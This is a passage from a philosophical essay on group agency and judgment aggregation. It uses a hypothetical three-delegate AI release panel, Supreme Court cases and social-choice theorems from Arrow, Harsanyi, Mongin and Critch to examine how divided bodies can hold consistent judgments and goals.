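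When the check finds a conflict, the body lists the judgments responsible. In September, the release panel votes two to one against a delay. The chair holds off on announcing a ruling and reports that this vote, the March finding and the June finding are inconsistent under the charter. If the panel could amend its charter, the list would also include the charter's test. The members then discuss which judgment to revise. They might revise the March finding, for example, if it relied on tests of an older version of the model. They vote on a proposed revision, and if it passes, the panel records the revised set of judgments. If it fails, they return to the list and try another revision.

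This can take a while, because each delegate on the panel disagrees with exactly one of the three judgments and will propose revising that one. Their second choices may not settle the matter. Suppose the government would revise the vote on delay first, then safeguards, then harm. The company would revise safeguards first, then harm, then delay. Civil society would revise harm first, then delay, then safeguards, because it would rather order a delay than certify safeguards it has seen fail. Majorities then prefer revising delay to revising safeguards, safeguards to harm, and harm to delay. This is Condorcet's paradox again, and the panel cannot resolve it unless a delegate gives way.

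If nobody does, Pettit's last resort is to contain the conflict. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a body that kept reasoning from inconsistent findings could justify any ruling. The panel might apply an agreed default to this one release and refuse to rely on the disputed findings in later cases. The panel would still hold inconsistent judgments, but they would do less damage.

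The procedure avoids the impossibility theorems by not requiring the panel's answer to each question to depend only on members' votes on that question. Its final answer on safeguards may depend on members' views on harm, or on which members the discussion persuaded, so nobody could calculate it from the first round of votes.

Pettit regards this as a form of reasoning, which he distinguishes from rationality. The robot that rights bottles keeps its beliefs and actions in order without considering whether they are. A person can also notice that some of her beliefs conflict, ask which has the least support, and change it. A group using straw votes can do the same, because its members ask those questions about the group's judgments as well as their own. Pettit thinks groups depend on reasoning more than people do, because no simple vote-counting rule can be trusted to keep a group rational.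 Its members have to watch for conflicts and repair them.

This is why he describes group agents as "made, not born". In response, Leo Townsend, another philosopher, asks who makes them. The founders of a multi-stakeholder body can't do it alone. They can require a record and a procedure for conflicts, but the members have to use them each time a conflict arises.

A body can authorise a subunit to do this checking and repair instead of the whole membership. A country does this when its legislature passes laws over many years, under changing majorities, and a high court decides how to read them together. The release panel could give a small legal committee the power to send back any ruling that conflicted with the record, or to decide which earlier finding should yield. The delegates would then not have to give way to each other, but this would also give the committee some of the panel's power.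 A committee with several members can also contradict itself, as high courts sometimes do.

### When a body agrees to change course and doesn't

A body can identify a conflict, agree on what to revise, and still fail to follow through. In *Akrasia, collective and individual*, Pettit treats this as a group's version of akrasia, or weakness of will. He draws on Plato's *Republic*, which compares the constitution of a city to that of the soul. A person is weak-willed, roughly, when she fails to do something that her own attitudes require and that she is in a position to do.

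His example is the editorial committee of an academic journal. Early in the year, the committee promises subscribers to freeze the price for five years. Later it decides to send submissions to external reviewers and accept their verdicts. It then has to decide whether to treat technical papers, which are expensive to produce, the same as other papers. The journal cannot safely do all three, because the reviewers might accept more technical papers than it can afford to publish at the frozen price. But if the committee has three members and each opposes a different policy, all three policies pass by two votes to one.

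Suppose the committee recognises the problem and agrees that it has to reject equal treatment because it has already promised its subscribers a price freeze. Two of the three members still favour equal treatment. One of them opposed the price freeze and thinks the journal could afford technical papers if it charged more. The other opposed external review and thinks the editors could keep costs down by choosing papers themselves. Both have consistent views, and neither sees why they should vote against a good policy to make up for a bad one they opposed. If both vote for what they believe, equal treatment passes again.

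The committee is weak-willed even though neither member is. Each member does what they think best, but the committee has concluded that it must do one thing and does another. To avoid this, at least one of the two has to ask what the committee's commitments require instead of which policies they would have chosen themselves. Each may hope that the other will do it. If each gives way half the time, independently, the committee will still break its own resolution in a quarter of cases.

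### A justice who gave way

In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), one member of the U.S. Supreme Court did what the journal's editors would not. Oreste Fulminante was in prison, where other inmates suspected him of killing a child. A fellow inmate, who was a paid FBI informant, offered him protection in return for the truth, and Fulminante confessed to murdering his 11-year-old stepdaughter. An Arizona jury heard the confession and convicted him, and he was sentenced to death, but the state's supreme court ordered a new trial without the confession.

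The justices disagreed about whether the informant had coerced the confession, whether using a coerced confession could ever be a harmless error (one that leaves a conviction standing because it made no difference), and whether it was harmless in this trial. The last column below shows the result that each justice's own answers supported:

| Justices | Coerced? | Could the error ever be harmless? | Was it harmless here? | New trial? |
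|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Scalia | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kennedy | No | Yes | No | No |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Souter | No | Yes | No view given | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes (5–4)** | **Yes (5–4)** | **No (5–3)** | **No (5–4)** |

The majorities on the separate issues required a new trial, but five of the nine justices had reasons to let the conviction stand. Justice Kennedy repeated that he did not think the confession was coerced, and acknowledged that most of his colleagues did. He then accepted their holding for this case, "in the interests of providing a clear mandate to the Arizona Supreme Court", and voted for a new trial, which changed the result from 5–4 against a new trial to 5–4 in favor.

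Justice White and the three justices who joined him also gave way on a point, though less conspicuously. They thought that using a coerced confession could never be harmless, but once a majority had decided otherwise, they applied the majority's test and found that the error had done harm. They wanted a new trial anyway, so the concession did not change the outcome they supported.

Concessions like Kennedy's are very rare. Stearns (1999), in *Should Justices Ever Switch Votes?*, counts only three known cases in which justices conceded an issue to a contrary majority to keep the Court's ruling consistent. He points out that this moves the inconsistency from the Court to the justice, whose vote no longer fits the reasoning in their own opinion. Kennedy's vote fits this description well, but he contradicted himself only if a vote is meant to report what a justice thinks the law requires. If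 a vote is instead meant to help settle what the Court should do, given what it has already held, his was consistent with his opinion.

Cohen, in *A Tale of Two Vote Switches*, uses two Supreme Court cases from June 2021 to argue that members may switch votes when the body would otherwise reach no decision, but need not do so merely to avoid a contradiction. In *United States v. Arthrex*, four justices wanted one remedy for a fault in the appointment of patent judges, one wanted another, and four saw no fault to remedy. Three of those who saw no fault switched to the first remedy, and Cohen defends them because the Court otherwise had no majority for any outcome. In *Borden v. United States*, Justice Thomas accepted an earlier ruling that he thought wrong, to avoid a judgment that conflicted with the majority views on the individual issues. Cohen thinks he had no need to, because the Court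 would have reached a decision either way. By that test, Kennedy had no need to switch either.

Cohen's evidence is *McDonald v. City of Chicago*, a 2010 case that established that the right to own a handgun applies against state and local governments. A majority rejected each of the two legal arguments for that conclusion, but a majority still accepted the conclusion. Lower courts have mostly applied the ruling without difficulty, though they disagree about what it means for non-citizens. People who only need to know the outcome of an oversight body's decision can likewise live with contradictory reasons, but a developer who wants to know what to fix, or anyone with a new kind of case, needs to understand the reasons.

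Davidson, in *The Mechanics of Judicial Vote Switching*, finds that whenever no outcome had a majority, at least one justice switched votes to create one. But he finds no case in which a majority of the Court adopted a rule requiring this, and he doubts that justices switch purely out of duty. In his view, a deadlock would normally leave the lower court's decision in place, so justices who dislike that decision have a reason to negotiate a different outcome. Members of other bodies would presumably also find it easier to give way when they disliked what a deadlock would leave in place.

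### Can an instructed delegate give way?

Kennedy answered to nobody for his vote, but a delegate to a multi-stakeholder body may have written instructions from a ministry, or work for an employer with money at stake. Such a delegate would find it much harder to cast a vote that their organisation thinks is wrong, though there are reasons to think it is possible.

A delegate can give way without their organisation changing its mind. Kennedy stated his disagreement in full and limited his concession to the case in front of him, and a delegate could do the same. An organisation can give instructions about procedure as well as answers. A ministry might tell its official to oppose a finding of serious harm, but to treat the finding as settled if the panel adopts it. It would have reason to do this if it expected to win at other times and wanted the losers to respect the record. Because straw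 votes are provisional, a delegate who lacks authority to concede can ask for time to get it.

However, organisations usually settle their instructions before anyone knows where a conflict will arise. A concession may also harm them outside the body. A campaign group that voted to certify safeguards it had seen fail could lose its supporters' trust, and a company that accepted a finding of serious harm might worry that it would be quoted in a lawsuit. A statement of disagreement would help only if the public or the court took notice of it.

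Rigid instructions can also be an advantage. Davidson notes that another legal scholar, Evan Caminker, compared vote switching to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly cannot steer tends to win. Since any one delegate can end the release panel's contradiction by giving way, organisations that bind their delegates can leave whoever remains flexible to do so. If only the civil-society delegate is free to use her judgment, she will give way every time, and her organisation will soon start instructing her too.

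Instructions therefore cause difficulty mainly when they cover only the answers. Founders could make accepting the body's recorded findings a condition of taking a seat, so that a delegate who gave way would be following the rules rather than defying an employer. They could also decide in advance who must concede, perhaps by rotation. If the organisations refused such terms, an authorised subunit whose members took no instructions would probably keep the body more consistent than the delegates would.

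### Changing a commitment and contradicting it

A body that never changed its mind would have the same fault as the sequential priority rule, but withdrawing a judgment is different from acting against one that still stands. If the release panel announces in September that new tests have overturned its March finding of serious harm, and lets the release go ahead, developers can work out how it will treat the next model of that kind. They cannot work this out if the panel lets the release go ahead while both of its findings in favour of a delay remain on record.

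The U.S. Supreme Court has several times reached inconsistent judgments without any justice being inconsistent. Legal doctrine requires the Court to uphold a precedent if and only if the precedent is good law and applies to the case. In eleven decisions before 2010, a majority agreed that the precedent was good law and a majority agreed that it applied, but the Court did not uphold it. Cohen identified this version of the doctrinal paradox, which Friedman and Weymark (2021) discuss in *Precedent-Based Judgment Aggregation in the U.S. Supreme Court*.

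One example is a 2007 case about whether taxpayers could challenge spending by the executive branch on religious grounds. An earlier ruling, *Flast v. Cohen*, had let them challenge spending authorised by Congress. Seven of the nine justices regarded *Flast* as good law, and six thought it applied to the new case. Only four accepted both points, so the taxpayers lost five to four. Only two justices wanted to overrule *Flast*, and the Court did not do so, but it did not follow *Flast* either.

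Friedman and Weymark report that when the Court considers overruling a constitutional precedent, the justices look at the quality of its reasoning, whether courts can apply it in practice, and whether it fits related rulings. They also ask whether the understanding of the facts has changed, and how much a change would harm people who have relied on the precedent. Most of these criteria would suit an AI oversight body. A developer may have spent months strengthening safeguards because of a finding that the panel now wants to drop. That is a reason for caution, but not for keeping a finding that new tests have refuted. The criteria do not include the arrival of a new delegate. A panel that reversed itself whenever a member was replaced might be consistent on any given day, but it would not be coherent, because its judgments would not last long enough to guide its actions.

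A charter could require the panel to withdraw a named earlier finding before issuing any ruling that conflicts with it. In the original split, this would stop the panel from quietly allowing the release, but it would not produce a ruling. Motions to withdraw the finding on harm and the finding on safeguards would each fail by two votes to one. To allow the release, the two delegates who oppose a delay would have to decide, in front of each other, which of them was willing to vote against their own view of the facts.

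## Can a body with divided members hold consistent goals?

The release panel has so far answered yes-or-no questions, but an agent also needs goals, which means preferring some outcomes to others. Suppose the panel can choose a full release, a restricted release to vetted customers, or no release, and its delegates rank these options as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
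| Company | Full release | Restricted release | No release |
| Government | Restricted release | No release | Full release |
| Civil society | No release | Full release | Restricted release |

The civil-society delegate puts a restricted release last because it would hand a dangerous model to a few large customers while keeping outside researchers from studying it. Each ranking makes sense by itself. But the company and civil society prefer a full release to a restricted one, the company and the government prefer a restricted release to none, and the government and civil society prefer no release to a full one. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, as in Condorcet's paradox.

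Whatever this panel chooses, two of its three delegates prefer the same alternative. If it votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes determines the outcome. If it can reopen its decisions, it might move from no release to a restricted one, then to a full one, and then withdraw the model, with a majority supporting each step. Such cycles needn't be common. If each delegate is equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, independently of the others, 12 of the 216 combinations (5.6%) produce a cycle.

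### From judgments to Arrow's theorem

Dietrich and List (2005) break rankings down into yes-or-no judgments in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*. The panel could ask whether a full release is better than a restricted one, whether a restricted release is better than none, and whether no release is better than a full one. Nobody can consistently say yes to all three, because the first two answers imply that a full release is better than none. If there are no ties, nobody can consistently say no to all three either. The other six sets of answers match the six possible rankings. Majorities of the panel say yes to all three questions, so its cycle is a discursive dilemma about which option is better.

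This lets Dietrich and List derive the best-known result in voting theory, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow considered rules that combine members' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. He required a rule to produce a group ranking for every combination of members' rankings. The group must prefer one option to another whenever all its members do, and its ranking of two options must depend only on how the members rank those two. Only a dictatorship meets these conditions. They are the conditions that leave only dictatorships for judgments on path-connected agendas, applied to questions about which of two options is better.

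The chains of inferences that connect the answers on such an agenda can even lead from an answer to its opposite:

- If a full release is better than a restricted one, and a restricted release is better than none, then a full release is better than none.
- If a full release is better than none, and a restricted release is better than a full one, then a restricted release is better than none.
- If a restricted release is better than none, and no release is better than a full one, then a restricted release is better than a full one.

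Each step relies on a different background assumption. If all the delegates accept it, the panel must too, so any delegates who can get the panel to accept the answer at the start of the step can also get it to accept the answer at the end. These steps link together, so delegates who can settle one comparison against the others' opposition can settle any comparison.

If every pair of delegates could do this, the rankings in the table would produce a cycle, so at least one pair can't. Since the panel has to rank the options one way or the other, the remaining delegate prevails over that pair on every comparison. A further step shows that gaining an ally can't hurt this delegate, who is therefore a dictator.

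Dietrich and List derive the theorem by treating a preference as a belief about which option is better. They suggest that anyone who thinks wanting is different from believing can instead read each answer as what a member wants the group to prefer. They prove the theorem for rankings without ties, and their method gives a slightly weaker result when members can be indifferent between options.

### Adding up strengths of preference

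Arrow's conditions let a body use only its members' rankings, which don't show how strongly each member feels. Choices between gambles can provide this information. Set each delegate's score for their favourite option at 1 and for their least favourite at 0. If the company's delegate is indifferent between a restricted release and a gamble with an 80% chance of a full release and a 20% chance of none, this delegate's score for a restricted release is 0.8. Economists call such scores utilities. The panel could add them up:

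| | Full release | Restricted release | No release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Government | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Civil society | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **1.3** | **1.8** | **1.6** |

The delegates' rankings have not changed, but the panel now has a consistent ranking, with a restricted release first and a full release last.

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a body must combine its members' goals in roughly this way if it meets certain conditions. The members and the body all choose whatever has the highest expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. They all agree on those probabilities. And whenever every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the body. The body's utility is then a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant:

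*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + *w*₃*U*₃ + *c*

The indifference condition makes the body's valuation of a gamble depend only on the members' expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two gambles, each member's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities for the two, and the body's valuation must likewise be the average of its own two valuations. A valuation that always averages in this way must be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, plus a constant.

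This consistency means that the panel sometimes overrules a majority. Two of its three delegates prefer a full release to a restricted one, but the panel prefers the restricted release. The panel also violates Arrow's condition that a group's ranking of two options depend only on how its members rank those two. If the company's score for a restricted release fell from 0.8 to 0.5, not releasing at all would rank first, even though no delegate's ranking had changed. Delegates therefore have a reason to exaggerate their scores.

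Harsanyi's theorem also leaves the weights open, so a body that gives the company all the weight satisfies it. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, notes that the weights can even be negative unless the body respects unanimous preferences as well as unanimous indifference. Scoring every delegate from 0 to 1 is also a choice about whose concerns count, because it treats a delegate who barely cares the same as one who cares a great deal. But once the founders have settled the weights, the panel has a fixed goal that stays consistent however much its members disagree about values.

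### When members disagree about the facts

Harsanyi assumed that members agree on how likely each outcome is, which delegates to a body overseeing AI often don't. Suppose the company and the civil-society organisation are tired of arguing over every new version of a model, and propose one decisive trial. If the model passes, the panel will exempt all later versions from review. If it fails, the developer must abandon it for good. The government's delegate will accept whatever the other two agree on, so only their interests count here. They value the possible results as follows, with carrying on as before set at zero:

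| | Chance of passing | Value if it passes | Value if it fails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 90% | +1 | −5 | +0.4 |
| Civil society | 10% | −5 | +1 | +0.4 |
| Panel, with equal weights | Any | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Both delegates want the trial because each expects to win it. But their values average −2 whatever the result, so a panel that weighted them equally would not hold the trial, regardless of what it believed about the model.

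Unequal weights don't help much. If the company has weight *w* and civil society 1 − *w*, the panel values a pass at *w* − 5(1 − *w*), or 6*w* − 5, and a failure at −5*w* + (1 − *w*), or 1 − 6*w*. A pass has a negative value if *w* is below 5/6, and a failure if *w* is above 1/6, so the panel loses either way at any weight between the two. Even a company weight just above 5/6 isn't enough if the panel's estimate of the chance of passing lies between the delegates' 10% and 90%, because the company then needs more than 11/12 of the weight before the panel approves a trial that both delegates want.

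Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* that a group can meet three conditions only if it takes its beliefs from a single member. First, the group must form its beliefs from its members' beliefs alone and its values from its members' values alone. Second, it must adopt any belief that all its members share. Third, it must never choose an option when another would be better for some members and worse for none, in the members' own judgment.

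Mongin's 1995 theorem applies even if the group does not combine beliefs and values separately. If members disagree enough, a body that maximises expected utility and follows their unanimous preferences must take either its probabilities or its utilities from one member. If it must also be indifferent whenever all members are, and prefer any option that some members prefer and the rest find at least as good, no rule meets all the conditions.

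The disagreement doesn't have to be as sharp as in the trial. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) considers two people who rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways and assign even slightly different probabilities to events. If events can be divided finely enough, there is always some event that one of them thinks more likely than not and the other thinks less likely than not. A plan that gives each person their preferred outcome in the case they think more likely will then appeal to both. Delegates to a multi-stakeholder body will usually meet these conditions.

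### Does every unanimous preference deserve respect?

A body could escape the conflict by sometimes refusing its members what they all want. Mongin defends this when members want the same thing for conflicting reasons, which he calls spurious unanimity. In his example, a poor country with old traditions might build a bridge to a richer, fast-changing neighbour. Some of its people expect the bridge to end the old way of life and welcome that. The rest value that way of life but expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but an organisation asked to pay for it could not adopt both sets of reasons, and the agreement gives it no basis for choosing between them. Mongin concludes only that this agreement is no argument for building the bridge, which may still be a good idea.

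He thinks the same problem can arise without uncertainty. If everyone knew that the bridge would end the traditions and help the poor, some might support it only for the first effect and others only for the second. This would undermine Harsanyi's theorem too, but requiring members to share reasons seems too strict for a body that has to act. Legislators can act together to protect a habitat for different reasons without any of them being wrong about the facts. In the trial, by contrast, at least one delegate must be badly wrong about the odds.

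Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, object to a body following its members' unanimous preference only when that unanimity rests on conflicting beliefs. In their example, two men both want to fight a duel because each is at least 85% sure of winning, and the payoffs are like those of the trial. They require a body to follow its members' unanimous indifference between options only when the members agree on the probability of each outcome. They prove that the body's utilities must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and its probabilities a weighted sum of theirs. With equal weights, the panel would put the chance of passing at 50% and reject the trial.

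*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes counting a unanimous preference only if some shared belief could justify it for everyone. The trial also fails this test, because it makes sense for the company only if the chance of passing is above 5/6, and for civil society only if it is below 1/6.

But averaging beliefs can discard evidence. Mongin imagines an urn of black and white balls, of which only a few, say 1%, are white. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, and an observer wants to know whether the number of white balls drawn is even. If both drew white, each thinks the other almost certainly drew black, so each puts the chance of an even number at 1%. The average is also 1%, but the observer can infer from such low estimates that both drew white, which makes an even number certain. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes the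 related objection that the rule proposed by Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler can force a body to follow a unanimous preference that its members would all drop if they pooled what they knew.

If the two people in Mongin's example told each other their estimates, each would work out the truth. Delegates to an oversight body should therefore share their evidence before anyone averages their beliefs, though a company may not want to reveal its test results.

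Averaging can also lead a group to abandon its own plans. In Dietrich's version of the duel, A and B's average beliefs give a 50% chance that A is stronger, 10% that B is stronger, and 40% that B has a better weapon. Suppose everyone then learns that B has no better weapon. Based on the group's average beliefs, A's chance of winning should rise to 50/(50 + 10), or 83%. But if each man updates his own beliefs and the group averages the results, it gets 72%. Given its combined values, the group favours a duel only if A's chance is above 80%. So it would plan to fight if B had no better weapon, then refuse after learning that he had none.

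Dietrich avoids this by combining probabilities geometrically. For each possibility, the group raises each member's probability to a power that reflects the member's weight, then multiplies the results. It then rescales these products so that they add up to 100%. The group gets the same probabilities whether it updates before or after combining. Dietrich proves that, under some mild conditions, only a group that combines beliefs in this way and adds up values as Harsanyi did can be rational both at any one time and over time. A drawback is that if one delegate with any weight was certain that a danger did not exist, the whole body would have to be certain too, because multiplying by zero gives zero.

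### Shifting weight towards the better forecaster

A panel that rejects the trial will disappoint two delegates who both expected to gain from it. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, works out what kind of policy would miss no such gains when two parties, perhaps companies or states, build a machine to act for both of them. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, note that the agent could also be a corporation, and the mathematics would apply equally well to a committee. A policy is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if no other policy would improve one party's prospects without worsening another's, with each party judging by its own beliefs.

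In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. An even split gives each of them 20, but if Alice gets the whole cake when it is red and Bob gets it when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

No robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can match this bet. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot splits the cake whatever its colour. Alice gets the whole cake if her weight is above 2/3, and Bob gets it if her weight is below 1/3. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two divisions tie, but however the robot chooses between them, either Alice or Bob expects less than 27.

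Critch proved that every efficient policy follows a particular pattern. It estimates how well each option serves a party by using that party's own beliefs. It also multiplies the party's starting weight by the probability that the party gave to what has since happened:

weight of party *i* after the evidence ∝ *wᵢ* × *Pᵢ*(evidence)

An efficient panel that started with equal weights would prefer the trial to carrying on as before, because it would use each delegate's own expected value of +0.4. If the model passed, the company's weight in later decisions would become nine times civil society's, since the company had given that result a 90% chance and civil society 10%. A second, independent result with the same probabilities would make the ratio 81 to 1. If civil society had given the next result a 90% chance and the company 10%, the ratio would fall back to 9 to 1.

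Differences in belief among members are a problem for a body that promises to pursue fixed goals. If its charter fixes how much each member's interests count, the members may find a deal that they all expect to be better, which gives them a reason to renegotiate. If the charter allows such deals, the body's goals shift towards those of the member who forecasts best. An accurate forecast is a good reason to trust a delegate's next forecast, but not obviously a reason to care more about what that delegate wants. Suppose the civil-society delegate had expected a serious accident within a year and none happened. An efficient panel would then give less weight to protecting the people whom a model might harm, although nobody had argued that those people mattered less.

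Such a body might still be an agent in Pettit's sense, because it would have a settled basis for updating its attitudes. An outsider who knew the rule and the members' forecasts could predict what it would do. The body could honestly promise to follow a policy, but not to keep the same priorities.

Critch's pattern and the idea of spurious unanimity suit different bodies. If the company and the civil-society organisation were risking only their own interests, their bet would be hard to object to. But an oversight body is supposed to act for the public, which didn't agree to the bet and would suffer much of the harm if a dangerous model escaped review.

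Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree after learning from each other. He also notes that they may misreport their beliefs to gain influence, and that an efficient policy can leave a party worse off than if it had never joined. Critch and Russell add that the parties must be willing to uphold the agreement after its bets are settled. A company whose weight had fallen to 1% might leave.

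If members have the same beliefs, their weights never change, and Critch's result reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum. For a body that wants fixed goals, agreement about facts therefore matters more than agreement about values.

### Vetoes and options that stay unranked

A body can also leave some options unranked. If every member can veto a change, the body moves only to options that all its members prefer to the present one. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a post called *Why Subagents?* that nothing is wrong with such an agent. A panel with cyclic majorities might pay a little for each change and end up where it started with less money. Nobody can exploit a committee with vetoes in this way, because each change is an improvement for every member, so no series of changes leads back to the start.

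Wentworth later changed his mind, and explains why in *Why Not Subagents?*, written with David Lorell. In their example, John and David share a pizza and can each veto a swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but David likes anchovy best and John likes it least. If they have mushroom, John vetoes a swap to anchovy. If they have anchovy, David vetoes a swap to pepperoni. So the pizza they end up with depends on which offers come first.

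No set of utilities can represent the pair's preferences by giving unranked pizzas the same utility. Anchovy would need the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, so those two would also have equal utility, but both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that John and David could do better by signing a contract in advance. John would sometimes let mushroom become anchovy, and David would sometimes let anchovy become pepperoni. They would use a lottery to decide who gives up his veto, with odds that make the two swaps equally frequent on average. If ten mushroom pizzas became anchovy and ten anchovy pizzas became pepperoni, they would have ten more pepperoni pizzas, ten fewer mushroom and the same number of anchovy, and both would be better off. Members who can make such contracts will keep finding improvements until the group has a complete ranking and acts like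 a single agent with a utility function.

Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive argument rather than a rigorous proof, and it assumes that the members share the same beliefs about future offers. If their beliefs differ, there may be no single lottery that appeals to both members. A bet might still appeal to both, and the group's priorities could then shift as Critch describes.

The argument applies more naturally to a committee than to a person with gaps in their preferences, because a committee has members who can bargain. But delegates with instructions may have no authority to give up a veto, and their successors may not honour any deal they make. On the release panel, the delegates would also bargain over other people's models. Civil society might agree not to block one release in return for the company's help in delaying another. The developer of the delayed model could fairly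 complain, since the charter's test for a delay depends only on the model under review.

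## Are group agents real, and how could an outsider recognise one?

A developer that gets a ruling from the release panel has dealt with three delegates. Philosophers disagree about whether the developer has also dealt with a fourth agent, the panel itself. Realists think some groups literally are agents, while their opponents think only the members are, even if it is useful to talk as if the group were one too.

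### The case for realism

The realist argument that List gives has two premises:

1. We cannot make sense of how certain organised groups behave without ascribing agency to them.
2. If we cannot explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, we have a provisional justification for believing that it really has that property.

It follows that we have a provisional justification for believing that those groups really are agents.

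List supports the first premise with examples from the social sciences. Economists model firms as rational agents, and one school of international relations does the same with states. Scholars often treat the Cold War as a game between two strategic players, the United States and the Soviet Union. List suggests that a profit-maximising firm fits the economist's picture of a self-interested, rational chooser better than any human being does. But the argument gives no reason to think that the pedestrians now on a street are an agent, because treating them as one wouldn't explain anything.

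The second premise applies a general view about how to decide what exists. We have reason to think that gravity and electromagnetic fields are real because physicists need them to explain what they observe. This justification is provisional because scientists may revise their theories or have a special reason to doubt one of them.

This argument has to be made separately for each multi-stakeholder body, and it shows that a body is an agent only if the body's own judgments explain something that its delegates' judgments do not. In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that groups often meet this condition. Majority votes on separate questions can contradict each other, so a group that must stay consistent sometimes has to reject its members' majority view on a question. Its attitudes therefore can't simply be inferred from theirs.

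The release panel illustrates this if it votes on the charter's two conditions and applies the charter to those results to decide on a delay. In 27 of the 64 possible combinations of answers, exactly one delegate favours a delay. The panel orders a delay in six of those cases and allows the release in the other 21. In these cases, someone who knew only where the delegates stood on the delay could not work out the panel's ruling.

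Every member of a group can also have an attitude that the group itself lacks. *Group Agents* (O'Madagain, 2012) gives the example of Cuba's governing party. Its members might all intend to have coffee with breakfast tomorrow, but it would be odd to conclude that Cuba intends to have coffee.

O'Madagain explains List and Pettit's view by comparing a group's attitudes to a shape made of dots. The dots determine the shape, but different dots could have formed the same shape, so it is not identical with any one set of dots. Similarly, the release panel orders a delay under 16 different combinations of the delegates' answers.

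The comparison matters because List and Pettit think both that group agents are irreducible and that all explanations of society should ultimately be about individuals. A review of *Group Agency* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* finds the book's main philosophical interest in the tension between these views. Critics can accept that a group depends on its members as a shape depends on its dots, and still ask why we need to attribute a mind to the group. The panel's ruling may not follow from the delegates' views on the delay alone, but it does follow from their views on all the questions, together with the decision rule.

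### Must a group agent be rational?

List and Pettit's argument assumes that group agents are rational. Without that assumption, majority votes could settle a group's judgment on every question, even if those judgments contradicted each other, and anyone could read the group's attitudes off the ballots. Sugden (2012) titled his critical notice of their book *Must Group Agents Be Rational?* Someone who rejects the assumption can still accept that group agents exist, while denying that they must be as consistent as List and Pettit require.

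Flanagan (2017) rejects it in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?* On his reading, the impossibility theorems show that the group intentions people talk about cannot all be both fully rational and determined by a rule from the members' attitudes. List and Pettit keep the rationality and give up the rule, but Flanagan thinks they should have kept the rule and given up the rationality.

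His reason concerns how we find out what someone intends. A prime minister knows what she intends and can tell her spokesman, so nobody needs to examine her brain. A committee's spokesman can consult only the members, and each member has special access only to their own mind. Outsiders can therefore identify the committee's intention only from the members' votes and the rule that turns those votes into a decision. If a group's intention has to come from a rule, and no acceptable rule guarantees rationality, some group intentions will not be fully rational.

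Flanagan finds support for this in how lawyers attribute a decision to a court because most of the judges voted for it, even when the published opinions show that the majority's reasons conflict. Dissenting in a 1949 case, U.S. Supreme Court Justice Felix Frankfurter complained that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result", but the result was still the Court's. Flanagan does keep a minimum standard. If a group's majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, he thinks we would hesitate to say the group intends any of them.

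Pettit's account of a group's voice offers a reply. If an authorised statement creates the group's attitude, the spokesman doesn't need access to a hidden mind. A developer can read the release panel's ruling and know what the panel decided without knowing how anyone voted. The developer still has to know that the charter authorises whoever signed the ruling, so Flanagan is right that outsiders rely on some rule. But a rule about who may speak for a body is different from a formula for turning votes into judgments.

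Flanagan also allows that Pettit's straw-vote procedure, which lets members who find a conflict vote on which judgment to revise, would probably produce rational intentions. He objects that people seldom have such a procedure in mind when they say what a group intends, and that courts don't take this further vote. His argument therefore describes bodies that only count votes well, but it doesn't show that founders can't design a better body. A panel with a working straw-vote procedure could be rational even though its rulings came entirely from its members' votes.

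Even then, its reasoning would have to start somewhere. O'Madagain points out that when the order of the questions affects the answers, a group needs a principle for ordering them. But any argument for that principle has connected parts, which the group would also have to put in order. He concedes that individual reasoning probably has the same limit, so this is a weak objection to a group that aims only to be as rational as a person.

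### Are groups only useful fictions?

Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, attacks the first premise of the realist argument. He accepts that a group's judgments can differ from its members', but denies that we need a group mind to explain them. He relies on a principle that List and Pettit share, that we should ascribe no more mentality to anything than its behaviour requires. List and Pettit compare explaining a group through its members to explaining a person through her neurons, which would miss the pattern in what she does. Moen replies that delegates, unlike neurons, make plans and take the decision rule and each other into account when they vote.

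In the release panel's original split, the company's delegate accepts only that the model could do serious harm, and the civil-society delegate accepts only that its safeguards are weak. Each may care most about the condition they accept or about the ruling. A delegate who cares most about the ruling may misreport a view on one of the conditions to prevent a delay. A delegate who cares most about one condition may vote for a delay, because under the charter a delay implies that the condition holds. The results are:

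| | Both care most about their own condition | Both care most about the ruling | One cares about each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the conditions | Delay | No delay | No delay |
| Vote on the delay | Delay | No delay | Delay |

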